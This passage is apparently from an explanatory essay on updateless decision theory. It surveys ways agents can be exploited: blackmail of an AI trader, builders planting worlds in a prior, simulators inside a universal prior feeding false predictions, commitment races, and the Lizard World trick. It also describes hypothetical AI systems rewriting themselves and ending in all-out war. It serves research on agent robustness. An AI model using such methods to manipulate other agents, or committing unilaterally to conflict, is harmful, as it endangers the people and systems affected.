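An agent can be open to similar pressure even if its prior already included No-mega. With limited computing power, it can't calculate the outside incentive B exactly, so it uses an estimate that changes as it thinks, and a small change can reverse its answer. A storyteller could supply a series of sound arguments that all push the estimate in the same direction. This would change the agent's estimate of B without changing the weights in its prior.

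A careful agent would treat arguments from an interested party as a biased sample, but nobody has a settled theory of how to do this. A commenter on Wei Dai's post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, who had spent months with Demski building UDT algorithms, reported difficulties with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows.

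### Offers from a real predictor

Suppose No-mega exists and wants agents to refuse to pay Omega. If No-mega is honest, it has to give $10,000 to every refuser it meets. It also influences an agent only to the extent that the agent's prior already assigned probability to such predictors, and it can't raise that probability by appearing after the prior is fixed.

A dishonest No-mega could save $10,000 by not paying. An agent that refuses Omega because its prior includes honest No-megas will refuse even if the No-mega it actually meets is dishonest. But the dishonest No-mega didn't cause the refusal and makes no money from it.

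### Blackmail

Threats can be cheaper to make than promises, because someone whose threat succeeds doesn't have to carry it out. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a case that they call counterfactual blackmail. An AI agent has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher, known for honesty, gets hold of its source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. The case then goes as follows:

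1. The researcher develops a virus that would crash the market and cost the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each.
2. The researcher predicts whether the agent would pay to stop the virus. Being very averse to risk, the researcher deploys it only if quite sure that the agent would pay.
3. Once deployed, the virus stays inactive for a day. The researcher sends the agent proof that it is there and demands $100 million, which is the only way to stop it.

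A causal agent that receives the demand pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing at least $150 million. The researcher foresees this and deploys the virus.

| Policy | What the researcher does | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if the demand arrives | Deploys the virus | $100 million |
| Refuse if the demand arrives | Does not deploy it | $0 |

A UDT agent compares the two rows and refuses. If the demand arrived anyway, the agent would still refuse and lose $150 million, even though it knew by then that the virus was real. It accepts a loss in one situation because of what the same policy gains in another, much as it does when it pays Omega. But with blackmail, a reliable predictor ensures that the situation with the loss never happens.

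Refusing can be best even if the prediction isn't very accurate. If the researcher always deploys the virus against payers, refusing has a lower expected cost as long as the researcher deploys it against fewer than two-thirds of refusers, since two-thirds of $150 million is $100 million.

This threshold also shows how UDT's resistance to blackmail depends on the prior. If the prior implies that more than two-thirds of blackmailers would go ahead whatever the agent did, the best policy is to pay. A cautious blackmailer could then take $100 million from an agent that overestimated how many blackmailers are reckless. A causal agent would pay that blackmailer under any prior.

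Choosing whole policies isn't enough to resist every form of blackmail. In a variant called retro blackmail, the researcher works from the agent's original source code, and the agent can rewrite itself after the theft. An agent that chooses the best policy but counts only causal effects sees no point in rewriting itself to refuse, because it can't change the copy the researcher already has. If it expects blackmail either way, it would rather lose $100 million by paying than $150 million by refusing, and Soares and Fallenstein note that it might even spend $49 million to avoid becoming an agent that refuses. A UDT agent refuses because it treats the researcher's prediction as depending on what its decision algorithm returns, wherever that algorithm runs.

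Soares and Fallenstein also describe a trick that works on evidential agents. An agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million if it received a certain message. The researcher sends the message only if either there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. In the message, the researcher explains this procedure and asks for the money.

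An evidential agent pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. A payer loses $100.2 million on average, mostly to the researcher, while a refuser loses $0.6 million. Causal agents and UDT agents refuse.

### Whoever sets the prior

Someone who sets an agent's prior can make the agent adopt any policy by adding a world that rewards that policy. Suppose an agent has $1 million in savings, and its utility is bounded so that no gain is worth more to it than $1 billion. A dishonest builder gives 0.1% probability to an added world in which the agent receives $1 billion if its policy is to give the builder its savings. That is just enough to make giving the savings away the best policy. The builder never has to pay the $1 billion, because the added world exists only in the agent's prior.

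Updating wouldn't reliably protect the agent, because the builder could add a world to the prior that the agent's observations never rule out, as Leike and Hutter do with their dogmatic prior. Anyone with this much control could also change the agent's utility function or add a line of code that transfers the money. This is a reason to be careful about who builds an agent, whichever decision theory it follows.

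An honest builder could still leave the agent vulnerable to other people. The imaginary critic in Demski's *In defense of open minded UDT* says that people should give a UDT agent exactly their own prior, because an agent with a broader prior would sacrifice things they want for the sake of worlds they don't believe in, and one whose prior contained too much knowledge might reject trade-offs they would endorse. But hardly anyone could write out their own prior, and a builder who used a universal prior instead would include a great many worlds without examining them.

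### Reasoners inside the prior

In *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, Paul Christiano argued that some of those worlds might contain adversaries. A universal prior doesn't penalise programs that take a long time to run, and a very short program can generate a whole universe in which intelligent life might evolve. The argument then runs roughly like this:

1. The inhabitants discover that their universe has simple laws. They realise that what happens there affects the predictions of anyone, anywhere, who uses a universal prior.
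2. They look for universes where somebody uses such a prior to make an important decision, and they simulate that person's observations.
3. They reproduce those observations in whichever part of their own universe the program reads out as its prediction. Their program keeps its weight as long as its predictions are correct, while programs that predict badly lose theirs.
4. At the decisive moment, they produce a false prediction that leads the person to do what they want.

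Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains why such a roundabout program might be the shortest one that fits the data. In a clumsy programming language, the shortest way to write a program may be to call a better language and write it there. Similarly, the shortest program for our observations may run a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. Xu guesses that a universe with intelligent life would take between 10 and 1,000 bytes to specify. Describing the circumstances of an important decision would take about a million bytes, so specifying the inhabitants' universe adds little to the total.

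Xu argues that the influence of inhabitants of different universes may not cancel, even though they want different things, because the prior penalises complexity so steeply that the simplest such universe might dominate. Even if 100 universes had equal influence, each could act with 1% probability instead of wasting effort opposing the others.

Another reply is that the inhabitants can't see which events in their universe the program reads out. They could get around this by sending the same message through many likely channels at once. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises the further objection that no program can compute a universal prior exactly, so reasoners inside a program can't strictly use one or simulate anybody who does. A commenter on that post answered that nearly every problem has faster and slower algorithms. The inhabitants might therefore use a faster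 one to anticipate what a slow reasoner will conclude.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* rejects an objection its author had long held. The objection was that if the universal prior is a sound way to form beliefs, and it implies that we may be in a simulation, then we should take that possibility seriously and nobody has attacked us. The paper argues instead that the universal prior makes a particular mistake that somebody could exploit. The prior doesn't assume that the predictor is a physical thing inside the universe it predicts, so it needs an explanation of why its data come from a computer and not, for example, from the inside of a star. A universe whose inhabitants simulate only decision-makers provides a simple explanation.

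The post quotes Wei Dai, who imagines a civilisation that builds a trillion working reconstructions of a decision-maker's planet. Each would have roughly as much weight as the real planet, so together they would dominate the decision-maker's predictions.

According to the same post, the argument requires that the simulators' universe be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and have plenty of computing power, and that the simulators care a great deal about influencing other universes. The writer guesses that nothing like this affects the universal prior "in practice". *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* claims that Christiano's reasoning doesn't really depend on the universal prior, so replacing that prior with another broad one might not remove the problem.

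A commenter on *Changing my mind* proposed treating the simulators like blackmailers. If they interfere only with agents that would go along with them, they will leave alone an agent whose policy is always to refuse. Another commenter replied that the agent needs beliefs to work out who is simulating it and why, and those beliefs come from the prior that the simulators have influenced. This is a good objection when the simulators work through false predictions, because the agent can't tell those predictions from its other beliefs. Refusing is more likely to work against simulators who make open threats.

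### Rivals who commit first

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options arose. They give in to credible threats and make threats whenever they expect them to work, so whoever commits first can control what the others do. In Chicken, for example, if one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Being first depends less on clock time than on what the agents know. An agent is at a disadvantage if it learns of a rival's commitment before making its own.

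Such agents have a reason to bind themselves as early as possible, and Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. This protects a UDT agent from some rivals. In the game of Chicken, for example, a rival gains nothing by throwing away the steering wheel if it can foresee that the UDT agent's policy is to drive straight regardless.

The danger is that the prior may contain very little information about the agent's rivals. Suppose a driver gains 1 by driving on while the other swerves, loses 1 by swerving and loses 10 in a crash. Driving on regardless is the better policy if the rival is more than about 82% likely to swerve. Two updateless drivers who each put this chance at 90% will both drive on, see each other coming and crash. Neither profits from the other's mistake. But if one of them had put the chance at 70%, it would have swerved, and a rival who knew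 this could have driven on safely.

An open-minded driver could avoid the crash by revising its prior when the rival fails to swerve, but that would give rivals a reason to pretend they never swerve.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think for a while about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for dividing gains fairly. They meet many years later and end up in all-out war. Kokotajlo argues that intelligent agents may not see this coming, because the pressure to commit early makes them commit before they have learned enough. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad to have been unable to make the commitment binding. However, Kokotajlo is unsure how big the problem is.

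Waiting to commit also has risks. *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda*, published in April 2026 by the Center on Long-Term Risk, looks for arrangements that make conflict less harmful for everyone involved. It describes one that leaves no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. It also warns that agents might lose the chance to use such arrangements if they don't commit to them early enough.

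### What only an updateless agent is exposed to

Muggers, dishonest builders and simulators who make false predictions can exploit both updateful and updateless agents. The blackmailers in Soares and Fallenstein's examples prefer updateful victims. Any agent that can make binding commitments may lose a commitment race, although a UDT agent is already bound by its prior when the race begins.

Unlike other agents, an updateless agent can be exploited through a world it knows it isn't in. Suppose its prior gives a 1% chance to a version of Lizard World where the lizards pay $50,000 to anyone who would, on Earth, give $100 to the first person in a green hat who asks for it. Under the prior, the expected reward is $500 and the expected cost of the gift is at most $99, so a UDT agent will make the gift. Anyone on Earth who works out the agent's prior can put on a green hat and collect $100 without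 offering or threatening anything, even though the agent knows it is on Earth.

If 1% were a reasonable probability for Lizard World, though, paying $100 for the prospect of $50,000 would be reasonable too, and the person in the hat would just be lucky. The trick exploits the agent only if its prior made Lizard World too probable, and the trickster still has to know that prior well enough to choose the right hat.
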